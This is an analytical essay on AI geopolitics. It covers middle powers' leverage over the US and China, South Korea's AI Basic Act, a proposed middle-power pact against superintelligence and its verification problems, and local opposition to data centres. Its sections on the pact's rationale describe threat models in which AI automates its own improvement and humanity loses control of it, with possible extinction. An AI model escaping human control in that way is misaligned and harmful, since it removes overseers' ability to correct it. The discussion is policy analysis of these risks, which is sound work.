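The United States and China compete for partners as well as customers, so a country that either might win over can ask for something in return. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls such countries technological swing states, meaning middle powers with enough technical capacity to matter to both sides and enough political freedom to work with either. Their leverage may come from strong research, a place in an important supply chain, submarine cables and data centres, or influence in the bodies that write standards, though they cannot force their rules on anyone.

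Tran's examples are South Korea, Singapore and India. All three lean further towards Washington on supply chains than the term suggests, since they all belong to Pax Silica, which India joined in February 2026.

### Who can verify an AI model

Tran starts from the premise that people can learn little about an AI model by looking inside it. The largest models contain hundreds of billions of parameters, and even someone who has them all may be unable to trace why the model gave a particular answer. Image models have mistaken huskies for wolves because of snow in the background. Researchers have tools that explain a model's answers afterwards, but two tools can give contradictory explanations of the same answer.

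Companies and governments also have reasons to withhold what they do know. Developers want to protect trade secrets, and governments increasingly treat model weights as a security matter.

Regulators therefore tend to judge the process around a model, such as who tested it, what they found and who is responsible if it fails. They have long approved medicines this way, relying on trials even when nobody fully understands how a drug works. Tran infers that authority passes to whoever runs the tests and issues the certificates. The United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, so a country that both trust could certify models, mediate, and translate between their rules.

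This argument combines two different problems, explaining a model's behaviour and finding out what a rival has built. A Singaporean tester has just as much trouble with the first as an American one. The second is mainly a problem of access, and a neutral tester can help only if both powers let it in. Tran gives no example of either power accepting a third country's certificate for a frontier model. The comparison with medicines also leaves out that drug regulators have authority because a company cannot sell a drug without their approval.

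Britain's experience in June 2026 is also discouraging. Its AI Security Institute got early access to Fable 5 because it was skilled at testing, but British users were still cut off.

Developers may still want outside testers for their own reasons. Choi Ki-young, the head of Anthropic's Korean business, told an industry conference in October that independent bodies should be able to monitor and audit frontier models. He added that companies could release models quickly if the checks were quick enough (심, 2026, *앤트로픽 "AI 개발 속도만큼 안전 검증도 빨라져야"*). A swing state could offer to do the testing, but if testing is voluntary, the developer can choose a different tester.

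### Delay and hedging in South Korea

Hedging means keeping ties with rival powers so that a break with one of them would not be ruinous. Tran argues that choosing a side is expensive to reverse, because the country has to adopt that side's standards and rebuild its supply chains. Delaying the choice then works like a financial option, whose holder pays a little now for the right to decide later, when it knows more.

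South Korea has obvious reasons to wait before choosing between the United States and China. It is an American ally, but more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Samsung and SK Hynix risked losing supplies for their memory plants there. The South Korean government obtained waivers that let the two companies bring in American equipment without a separate licence for each shipment. Tran treats these waivers as an option that gave the companies time to decide what to do with the plants.

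But Washington could cancel the option at any time. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would end the waivers, and reportedly replaced them with approvals for 2026 only. Tran also cites South Korea's place in the top tier of an American rule on AI chip exports, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

Taiwan's government does not hedge between Washington and Beijing, yet TSMC had a similar waiver for its plant in Nanjing, lost it at about the same time and also received a one-year approval. The waivers therefore probably had more to do with American reluctance to hurt allied companies than with fear that South Korea would move closer to China. They concerned equipment for chip plants and placed no limits on any AI developer.

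### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Tran counts the AI Basic Act as further evidence of South Korea's autonomy. Parliament passed the law in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires labels on AI-generated content, sets duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical care and lending, and has a separate clause on the most advanced models.

That clause applies only if a model was trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, uses state-of-the-art technology and threatens grave harm to people's basic rights, according to 윤 (2026) in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*. The developer then has to identify, assess and reduce the risks and keep monitoring the system. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that, just before the law took effect, the government said no existing model in South Korea or abroad met the conditions. By outside estimates,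 American developers had already passed the computing threshold, so officials were presumably relying on the other two conditions, which depend much more on judgement.

The penalties are small. A company that ignores an order to correct a violation faces a fine of at most 30 million won (about $20,300). With annual revenue of $70 billion, OpenAI would earn that in about nine seconds. The maximum European fine for a company of that size is roughly 100,000 times larger. The Korea Herald reports that the government will not investigate companies or impose sanctions for at least the first year, and may extend this grace period.

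The law does give officials someone to question, because it requires some foreign AI companies to appoint a representative in South Korea. The requirement applies to companies with global revenue of 1 trillion won (about $680 million), domestic revenue of 10 billion won or a million daily users in the country, according to *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026). OpenAI and Google met these criteria in January, according to *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026).

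The rules on high-impact uses are less clear about whom they cover. At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. The bank might argue that it provides loans, not AI, so the law does not apply and it need not tell applicants about the software. Kang wanted the law clarified to rule out this reading, 김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. By September, companies had asked the ministry only about ten times whether a service was high-impact, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). The ministry hopes to publish clearer guidelines in January 2027.

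Some members of parliament want a stronger law. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, without having to show that a model met all three conditions. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. But other bills would loosen the labelling rules, and the government has shown little interest in restraint. When American developers called for a slower pace in September, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that South Korea was in no position to slow down.

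The Act is thus more useful as a basis for later rules than as a present constraint. It has had some effect on South Korean companies, with Naver, Kakao and several others setting up safety teams and risk management systems, according to 경향신문's *AI기본법 후속 법령 시행…생성성 AI 표시 의무 본격 시행*. There is no comparable evidence that a foreign frontier developer has changed a model because of the Act.

### Selective alignment in Singapore

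Selective alignment means working with different powers on different tasks without fully joining either side. A country might cooperate with the United States on cybersecurity and with China on digital trade. It is easier to revise an agreement on standards than to move a chip plant, and Tran thinks Singapore can align selectively more easily than South Korea because its strengths are in data governance, cybersecurity and standards.

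Singapore published its first model framework for governing AI in 2019 and has updated it since. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a toolkit companies can use to test their own AI systems against principles such as fairness and transparency. The following year Singapore and the American standards agency, NIST, published a guide that matches AI Verify's requirements to the American ones, so a company that has met one set can see how much of the other it has already covered. This is probably the clearest practical example of what Tran means by translating between rule systems, although matching AI Verify to China's rules would be a harder test.

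Singapore has since moved from toolkits towards outside testing. In a 2025 pilot it paired companies that use generative AI with specialist testers, and in January 2026 it published a framework for AI agents. But most of this work concerns finished applications, such as a bank's chatbot, and companies take part voluntarily. AI Verify has no pass mark and does not guarantee that a system is safe. It is some way from a certificate that one great power would rely on to judge another's models.

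Tran also argues that Singapore's audit rules gain authority across the region because so much of South-East Asia's data passes through its cables and data centres. This seems doubtful, because a Thai company does not have to follow Singapore's audit rules just because its data crosses Singapore, and American companies run many of the data centres. Singapore has more influence over who may build data centres on its territory. It largely stopped approving new ones between 2019 and 2022, then approved a few on strict conditions about energy use. It could also attach safety conditions, but developers could then rent space in Malaysia instead.

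Singapore has had more success bringing the two sides together. In 2025 it hosted American and Chinese researchers, including some from leading developers, who agreed on a list of priorities for AI safety research. The list did not require developers to do anything. Singapore also signed the September 2026 call for international control of frontier AI.

### Normative intermediation in India

Tran's third mechanism, normative intermediation, means translating between rival ideas about what AI rules are for. India belongs to the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia, and is also prominent among developing countries, so it can propose wording that both groups accept. Tran's main example is the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi, where India promoted development and inclusion alongside safety. According to Tran, other governments then had to include these aims in their own proposals to appear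 legitimate.

Tran expected India's AI summit of February 2026 to add to this influence, and in one respect it did. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* reports that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration. The United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier, so India had found wording that Washington could accept.

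The declaration requires very little of developers, who could comply with all of it without changing a training run. It has seven principles, including wider access to AI resources, energy efficiency and trustworthy systems. It proposes the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and good practices, and takes note of a charter on spreading access to AI. Both are voluntary and non-binding, and the passage on security endorses "industry-led voluntary measures".

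The declaration has far more signatories than the tipping point that Finnemore and Sikkink proposed for a new norm, and they include the two states that matter most for frontier training. But the norm it supports is that more people should have access to AI, which many poorer countries have good reason to want. The first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in 2023, was mainly about the dangers of frontier models, and the emphasis has since moved away from them. If India's diplomacy contributed to that change, normative intermediation reduced the pressure on developers.

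Business Standard reports that the summit also attracted pledges of more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment. A host that wants such investment has a reason to keep the declaration mild.

### What the study claims about cause and intention

Tran's study identifies ways in which a country's position can give it influence, whether or not its government planned to use them. Tran does not claim that a more central position always brings more influence, or offer a full causal theory. The study uses ideas from network theory to describe the three cases but does not measure the networks. Tran acknowledges that three cases are a small selection and that the study pays little attention to companies or the EU.

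The case studies make stronger claims. Tran writes that South Korea "leverages strategic opacity" to gain bargaining power, and that its ambiguity is calculated rather than a result of indecision. But a government that cannot agree on a China policy might behave the same way. Cabinet minutes showing a deliberate choice to delay would help distinguish the two, as would evidence that Washington gave hedgers a concession it refused to loyal allies. TSMC's waiver suggests that evidence of such a concession may be hard to find.

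### Threatening to switch suppliers

A hedging country has the most bargaining power if it can stop using one side's technology. Anirudh Suri, the investor and Carnegie India scholar who wrote the Hindustan Times article on switching to open-weight models, also proposes that middle powers prepare to use European chips based on RISC-V, a design standard that anyone may use. The United States would then have to offer better terms, including more technology with fewer conditions. Switching chips would be harder than switching models, since even a European design needs a manufacturer such as TSMC.

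Suppose a developer raises the price it charges a country by D dollars a year. Switching would cost the country M dollars once, to rewrite software, retrain staff and buy chips. It would also lose P dollars a year because the new model was less useful, after subtracting the old fees it no longer paid. If the country expects to use the new model for T years, it should carry out its threat only if

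D > P + M/T

The table uses invented figures and assumes three years of use.

| What the country threatens to move | Yearly price rise avoided | Yearly cost of switching | Is the threat credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, without preparation | $2 billion | $3 billion + $6 billion/3 = $5 billion | No |
| Everything, after preparation | $2 billion | $3 billion + $1.5 billion/3 = $3.5 billion | No |
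| Only routine work, after preparation | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion + $1.2 billion/3 = $0.9 billion | Yes |

Preparing before a dispute makes the threat more credible because the country has already spent the money. A country can write its software to work with several models, regularly test a second model on real tasks and keep enough chips to run it. South Korea is doing some of this. A government task force plans to check at least ten combinations of Korean models and Korean AI chips, according to 세계일보's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동*.

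A threat to move most of a country's business can be more credible than a threat to move all of it, because open-weight models' lag behind frontier models matters least in routine work. In the third row, the country keeps the frontier model for its hardest work and takes the rest of its business elsewhere. The developer could respond by charging much more for the remaining work, so the country would want a long contract for that work before making its threat.

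Switching also carries political risks, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese and a Pax Silica member that relied on them could expect objections from Washington. Running a model on its own computers protects a country from a foreign cut-off, but the original developer can no longer monitor misuse or withdraw the model if someone finds a dangerous flaw. A country that left an American developer over safety could end up using a model with weaker safeguards.

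### Better terms without restraint

The main objection to hedging as a way to constrain AI developers is that hedgers usually ask for benefits rather than limits on development. Suri proposes that middle powers require AI companies to build local data centres, share model weights, invest in research and train engineers in return for market access. These demands would cost the companies money, but none would limit what they train, and new data centres would add to the computing power available to them.

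The formula for switching helps explain why a hedger would choose such demands. India keeps the whole saving if a threat wins it a lower price, but it receives only a small share of the benefit if the threat makes a developer test its models more carefully, because people everywhere benefit. India's share may be worth less than what it would lose by switching, even if the gain to the world is many times larger. The same threat can therefore be credible in a dispute over price but not in one over safety. A group of countries would capture more of the benefit, but swing states have good reasons to seek separate deals, as Suri acknowledges.

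Hedging may still help restrain developers indirectly. A country with a second supplier has less to fear from a cut-off, so it can fine or inspect a developer at lower risk. Suri also wants middle powers to agree on safety standards that foreign companies would have to follow in their markets, which would constrain developers if those countries enforced them. Whether middle powers used their freedom this way would depend on how much they cared about safety, and Bae's answer in September suggests that South Korea's government cares more about keeping up.

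South Korea could ask for more at little expense. Since July 2026 its public bodies have had to consider AI products first when they buy goods and services, and companies with a government certificate get an advantage in bidding, 경향신문 reports. The certificate confirms that a product uses AI. The ministry could also require a safety test before issuing it.

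## A proposed pact of middle powers against superintelligence

At the end of 2025, researchers at the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI proposed that middle powers jointly stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is much more ambitious than hedging between the two superpowers, which countries mostly do to get better terms from both. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht credits the proposal with honesty about what it would take to influence frontier development from abroad, but thinks it would be almost impossible to persuade the governments concerned to adopt it.

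### The dangers the pact is meant to prevent

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, sets out the reasoning behind the pact. It considers the possibility that AI systems could take over the work of improving AI. Whoever had the best AI would then improve it fastest, so their lead would keep growing. Eventually they could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", military superiority that no other state could resist. Superpowers that expected this would race to gain that advantage first.

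On this account, such a race probably ends in one of three ways. The winner may permanently dominate every other state, or it may lose control of its AI, after which humanity dies out or never regains power. The third outcome is a major war, which starts when a superpower that sees itself falling behind attacks its rival's AI programme while it still can.

Middle powers could do little about any of this alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding chips or chipmaking machines, but the paper predicts that superpowers would develop their own supply chains within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but its rivals would not know exactly what would provoke it, and it would have no smaller step to take first.

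The remaining option, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", is for a middle power to ally itself with one superpower and hope for the best. The wager succeeds only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a war and then respects its ally's sovereignty. If a government gave its patron a 50 percent chance of winning and an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the other three conditions, the wager would have about a one in four chance of success.

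Much of this argument depends on the doubtful claim that a lead would keep growing. AI research needs chips and experiments as well as ideas, so a company with a million automated researchers might still have to wait for hardware. Followers can also copy the leader, as Chinese developers do through distillation. If those limits persist, one superpower could stay a year ahead for a long time without being able to dominate anyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the effects of superintelligence on international relations as very hard to predict. But a government does not need to be sure of the argument to worry about it, because the predicted outcomes would be irreversible.

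### How the pact would work

Governments would sign a binding agreement that took effect only when its members accounted for at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and at least 20 percent of its population. Until then, a government could show it was willing to take part without giving up much or provoking a superpower.

The population requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because the European Union produces about a sixth of the world's output but has only 5 or 6 percent of its people. The EU and India together would just about meet both requirements. Without India, the EU would need roughly six more countries, for example Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh and Japan.

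India could therefore demand large concessions in return for joining. Russia had similar leverage over the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which could not take effect without Russian ratification once the United States stayed out. Russia ratified the protocol in 2004, months after the EU agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

Once the pact was in force, members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from countries outside the pact. One precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which limits trade in certain chemicals with non-members. Since all the frontier developers are American or Chinese, hospitals and banks in member countries could lose much of their access to the best models. Their own governments would be imposing a restriction similar to the American cut-off of June 2026, with no end date.

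Members would also need a way to check that neither they nor anyone else was doing forbidden research. The proposal relies on a separate verification system for this, such as the one drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work towards superintelligence.

The pressure on outsiders would depend on how dangerous their research was. Members would agree in advance on a series of red lines and on the response to each breach, escalating from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would act together, so that a superpower could predict the response and would have to spread any retaliation across the whole group. Members would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack, and in extreme cases could claim the right to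 use force against it in self-defence.

Each new member would take another market and supplier away from those outside, so the pact should attract members faster as it grows. At some point a superpower might do better by joining than by racing, because joining would cut its rival off from most of the world economy. The rival would then have little choice but to follow, and both would accept inspections.

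The last step, in which a superpower joins, is the hardest to believe. At 20 percent of world output, the pact's economy would be smaller than that of the United States, which produces about a quarter. The first superpower to join would also have to stop its own most dangerous research and trust the others to stop its rival's. A trailing country loses less from a freeze than the leader does, so China might have more reason to join first. But China is the largest trading partner of many middle powers, and they would have to be ready to embargo it before it had any reason to join.

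### The place of weaker states in other designs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who wrote MIRI's draft agreement, start with the superpowers instead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they treat the United States and China as indispensable. They expect an American pause alone to gain only about six months, and a joint US-Chinese pause that isn't enforced in other countries to gain perhaps a couple of years.

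The two governments would form the first Executive Council. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the proposed limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. People could continue using existing models.

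Weaker states would join on terms set by others unless they had something the enforcers needed. MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key participants because of their place in the chip supply chain, and Scher and colleagues expect that states with such leverage might get seats on the council. Poorer members would receive technical help and access to shared computing power for approved uses. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and could not buy advanced chips. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and the others could still act against it afterwards.

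Scher and colleagues expect nearly every other country to follow the United States and China. *The Closing Window* (2026) is less confident, because countries not clearly aligned with either would be harder to bring into an agreement between the two. Middle powers could then obstruct the agreement, or ask for something in return for supporting it.

Another design relies on threats between great powers. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the argument of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a great power to fear for its survival if a rival comes close to building superintelligence on its own, and to disrupt the rival's project by cyberattack or, as a last resort, military force. If every great power expects this, none should try to race ahead. Most middle powers could not credibly make such a threat. They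 might help keep chips from terrorists and hostile states, but they would have no say over when a great power struck.

A later proposal, written with France, Britain and the EU in mind, extends the sabotage argument to what it calls multi-sovereign deterrence, in which weaker states share the power to stop a project. An international organisation would gather most frontier computing power at a few secure sites and supervise AI development there. Member states would hold remote off-switches for the chips, and a minority of them, perhaps 30 percent, could together shut the chips down. This threshold would be low enough that a group of powerful states could not protect a dangerous project, but high enough that one government could not shut down the whole system on a whim.

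The scheme advises the Europeans to form an open coalition, which could start with only the Benelux countries, and to persuade others that passing certain levels of AI capability outside a common framework threatens everyone. It advises France and Britain to make their nuclear forces harder to disable. It also advises the Europeans to announce in advance when they might intervene, but in deliberately vague terms. The scheme's author is unsure whether this approach would do more good than harm.

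The pact requires clear red lines, which help many governments act together because each can see when its duty begins. Vague lines would make it easier to avoid an unwanted fight, but thirty governments would probably disagree about whether anyone had crossed them. A large coalition therefore needs clear lines more than a small one does, but it is also more likely to be committed to a response that some of its members no longer want.

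### Bilateral pressure and defection

One reader objected that although the pact's members are supposed to share the burden of retaliation, the United States could press each one separately and make it attractive to leave early. Alex Amadori, who co-wrote the proposal, called this a good point that there had not been time to address in the first version. He suggested that very heavy penalties for leaving might help.

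To illustrate what such penalties could do, suppose the pact has ten members, and each gains $10 billion a year from trade with each of the others. The United States imposes tariffs that cost each member $60 billion a year, but lifts them for any country that leaves the pact. The remaining members punish any country that leaves by ending all trade with it.

| Members that have already left | What the next one loses by leaving | What it regains | Extra inducement it needs |
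|---|---|---|---|
| None | $90 billion | $60 billion | $30 billion |
| One | $80 billion | $70 billion | $10 billion |
| Two | $70 billion | $80 billion | None |

Each departure makes the next one easier, because a country that leaves can trade again with those that left before it. Washington could therefore break up the pact by offering two members slightly more than $40 billion a year. The other eight would then leave without being paid, after which Washington could stop paying the first two.

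Heavier penalties for leaving would make it more expensive for Washington to win members over. If each trading relationship within the pact were worth $15 billion instead of $10 billion, Washington would have to win over three members, at a total cost of about $135 billion a year. But a pact cannot take away more trade than its members have with one another, and ending that trade also hurts the countries that impose the penalty. A government that doubts the pact will last also has more reason to stay out if leaving is expensive.

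These figures are a reason to start with countries that already trade heavily among themselves. EU members do, and they set their tariffs jointly, so Washington cannot easily offer one of them a lower general tariff. It can still single out the products that matter most to one country, or threaten to withdraw troops. The EU would also need India or several other large countries to bring the pact into force, and these would be the obvious ones for Washington to approach. The United States has already linked tariffs on European steel to the EU's digital rules, which are much milder than the pact, so it would presumably do far more against a group that wanted to stop its leading companies' research.

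Leicht's judgement that the pact has "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection" therefore seems right for governments that think mainly in terms of trade. Amadori's fuller answer is that they would have to think differently. A lower tariff would not tempt leaders who believed that an American superintelligence would, even at best, end their country's independence.

### How much members would have to believe

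The more likely a government thinks catastrophe is, the more it should be willing to give up to avoid it. Other things being equal, a government that puts the chance at 10 percent should accept sacrifices a hundred times as large as one that puts it at 0.1 percent. Experts also disagree about the danger. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 percent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

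MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that a serious enough threat can unite even enemies. Churchill had opposed communism all his life but supported the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 percent of its annual output. If governments came to see superintelligence as a comparable danger, they might accept costs that now seem absurd.

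The German threat was obvious to Moscow in 1941. MIRI accepts that the threat from superintelligence is less clear and does not come from a hostile state in the usual sense, though it expects the danger to become clearer with time. A coalition that waits until then may have little time left to act. Amadori is more hopeful about changing opinion beforehand, because he thinks most people do not know that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and would object if they knew.

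The proposal also appeals to governments' fear that one superpower will dominate them permanently, which should persuade some leaders to join even if they do not expect AI to escape human control. But a government that fears only Chinese domination could decide to help the United States win, and one that fears both superpowers might want a superintelligence of its own. Of the two fears, only the fear of losing control of AI gives a government reason to consider a friendly country's project as dangerous as a hostile one's.

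Forethought, for example, takes superintelligence seriously but advises middle powers to help the United States and bargain for access to its AI. It recommends that they keep their bargaining power by building factories, robots and chips, and by maintaining any nuclear deterrent they have. It says they should then try to ensure that the superintelligence, once built, refuses to crush them. This is a better version of the Vassal's Wager because the ally gets something before the race ends, but it still depends on the United States keeping its promises when it no longer needs its allies.

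Most governments now seem closer to Forethought's advice than to the pact. All the main chip-supplying countries take part in the American-led Pax Silica, and South Korea's science minister has rejected a slower pace for his country. Leicht adds that middle powers are short of money and influence and would not want to use either on a global mission. He nevertheless expects that if AI damages their economies badly enough, some countries in the chip supply chain might try to halt its development, even if doing so would be ruinous for them.

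### The risk of escalation

Any pact that depends on force as a last resort could start the war it is supposed to prevent. Members would hope that economic pressure made a superpower give way before force was needed. But a government that expected superintelligence within a few years might endure an embargo for that long, and members would then have to use force or admit they had been bluffing.

The pact's claim to a right of self-defence would also have a weak legal basis. The United Nations Charter allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and the pact's members cannot decide for other states that training a model is such an attack. The United States and China could each veto any Security Council resolution supporting the members. Even a valid legal right would be of limited use to countries with far weaker armed forces than their opponent's.

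France, Britain and India have nuclear weapons, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes deterrence by a nuclear-armed middle power as "exceedingly shaky". The pact's economic measures partly answer that criticism by giving members options short of a nuclear threat. They do not make the nuclear threat itself more believable, because few people would expect France to risk nuclear retaliation to stop a training run in the United States.

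*The Closing Window* argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. This may be true of the United States and China, which would be giving up a great deal. But a middle power with no frontier developer gives up almost nothing by promising not to build superintelligence, so its signature is weak evidence that it would fight to enforce the pact.

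Joining the pact would be especially risky for Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI race makes a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. If Taiwan joined and stopped selling chips to American companies, the United States would have less reason to defend it. The pact might therefore have to do without the supplier that could put the most pressure on American developers.

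Doing nothing also carries a risk of war. If rival superpowers believed that the loser of the race would lose everything, one of them might attack the other even if there were no pact. MIRI's *Summary* presents an international agreement partly as a way to avert such a conflict. An agreement that includes the superpowers should do this better than one formed against them, since each could see what the other was doing. The middle-power pact would offer that reassurance only if it got both of them to join.

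### Detecting a forbidden project

Members must detect a breach before they can punish it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the prospects for detection are fairly good, because a project to build superintelligence would look different from ordinary civilian AI. Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity.

It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. The same data centre can run existing models for customers one week and train a new model the next. Better training methods also cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year, by one common estimate. After three years at that rate, a training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that needs about 27 times as many operations today. MIRI's draft would therefore restrict some research into better methods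 and let a technical body change the computing limits immediately if a delay would be dangerous.

Weapons inspectors have missed secret programmes that left more physical evidence than software does. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a weapons programme that employed about 40,000 people. Western intelligence agencies greatly underestimated it until defectors revealed its size. An AI programme might need far fewer people, especially if AI did much of the research.

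*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) recommends making agreements against secret AI projects before anyone has built one. Governments could, for example, track the location of every AI chip and ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Such rules would help the pact a great deal, but they would need the superpowers' consent, which the pact's members cannot assume at the start.

Until then, members would have to rely on spies, satellite images, chip orders and people inside the companies. Many French and British engineers work for American developers, and some might warn their governments. Britain, Canada and Australia depend for much of their other intelligence on the United States, which would be a country they were trying to watch.

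Many alarms would also be false if real breaches were rare. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that a superpower crosses the most serious red line, and that members detect 80 percent of real breaches but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. In a thousand years there would be 50 breaches, and members would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Any given alarm would have only about a 30 percent chance of being genuine.

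Members can lift sanctions imposed by mistake, but they cannot undo an attack, so the most severe responses would need much better evidence than the early ones. A fixed response to each red line would have to leave time to check the evidence, but that delay would also help a superpower that had broken the rules.

### Whether the pact could form in time

The European Coal and Steel Community, which placed its members' coal and steel industries under joint control, is one encouraging precedent for the pact. France proposed it in May 1950, six governments signed the treaty 11 months later, and its institutions were working by August 1952. The landmine treaty took about as long, entering into force 29 months after Canada invited countries to negotiate it. The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to enter into force after its adoption, largely because a few countries could block it.

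If governments began talks in January 2027 and matched the coal and steel timetable, the pact would be working in the spring of 2029. By then, the length of tasks that AI can complete would have grown more than a hundredfold if it doubled every four months, the rate used earlier. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median forecasts for when AI will be able to automate its own research and development range from 2028 to 2033. So even a pact negotiated very quickly could start after the earliest of these dates.

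The pact would then have to grow well beyond its starting size before it could isolate a superpower. Its trade measures, like any cut in chip supplies, would also take time to work. The pact seems unlikely to have much influence on a superpower before 2030, even if Europeans and Indians negotiated a treaty as quickly as six neighbouring countries.

Amadori accepts that leaders who think superintelligence is two to five years away would make enormous sacrifices to get it first, which is why the proposal includes a right of self-defence. He thinks severe economic measures could still slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to build a stronger military deterrent. But a superpower that feels enough urgency to endure sanctions would also be more likely to treat this build-up as a threat. Some middle powers would also be rearming against countries they rely on for defence.

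The pact would have a better chance if its members negotiated the text, compared intelligence on data centres and decided what evidence each response required before they agreed on the threats. This work would be slow, but they could do it without placing an embargo on anyone, and no government appears to have started.

ControlAI has also appealed directly to Washington. In June 2026 its founder urged the United States to ban superintelligence at home and seek a treaty with other countries while it was still possible to monitor compliance (Miotti, 2026, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*).

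## Permits, lawsuits, inquiries and staff letters

Under existing law, and without a treaty, a town council can refuse a building permit, authors can sue a developer, a parliament can question the developer's executives, and the developer's staff can object in public. Their aims are much more modest than those of the proposed pact, and most of them are not trying to slow AI. The town councils that matter most are in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power.

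### Local opposition to data centres

To run the chips it has bought, a developer needs suitably zoned land, environmental permits and usually a grid connection, and American towns, counties and states have a say in all of these. Residents worry about water, noise and electricity bills, and often see little benefit. A data centre typically has only 30 to 60 full-time workers, according to *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026), a study of Georgia. A few politicians also see data centres as a way to control AI itself. Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would stop data centre construction until Congress protects the public from the dangers of AI.

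Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found active groups opposing data centers in 49 states, and the number of groups had more than doubled in three months. Fortune (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) give Data Center Watch's figures for other periods. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) explains that Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts only the projects that opposition has stopped. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives the value of the investment involved.

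| Period | What the count includes | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

These figures shouldn't be added together, because a project can be delayed in one quarter and blocked in the next, and the last row uses a narrower definition than the others. Many of the projects might never have gone ahead anyway. Analysts at Bernstein consider only about 35 percent of the planned American pipeline credible, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*.

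The amount of computing capacity delayed is a better measure. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, compared more than 300 local moratoriums with the records of individual projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports that the moratoriums were likely to delay only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts SemiAnalysis expects to open in the United States in 2027. New capacity is more than doubling each year, and at that rate 6 percent is roughly one month's growth.

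The moratoriums have so little effect because most only stop officials from accepting new applications. They do not cancel existing approvals, and many will expire before the next project needs approval. Others do not cover the land where developers plan to build. Michigan has 45 moratoriums that affect almost no planned capacity, and SpaceX's planned site in Brownsville, Texas, is on land that the city had removed from its limits. One Pennsylvania township did delay a project by adopting its pause before the developer, NorthPoint, had filed for an exception. NorthPoint now has to wait until 2027 for local approval, but it is still pursuing the project.

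Developers can also overcome local refusals. Fortune reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later. The site is part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Mondaq reports that developers have challenged moratoriums in court and that several local governments have withdrawn or replaced theirs in response.

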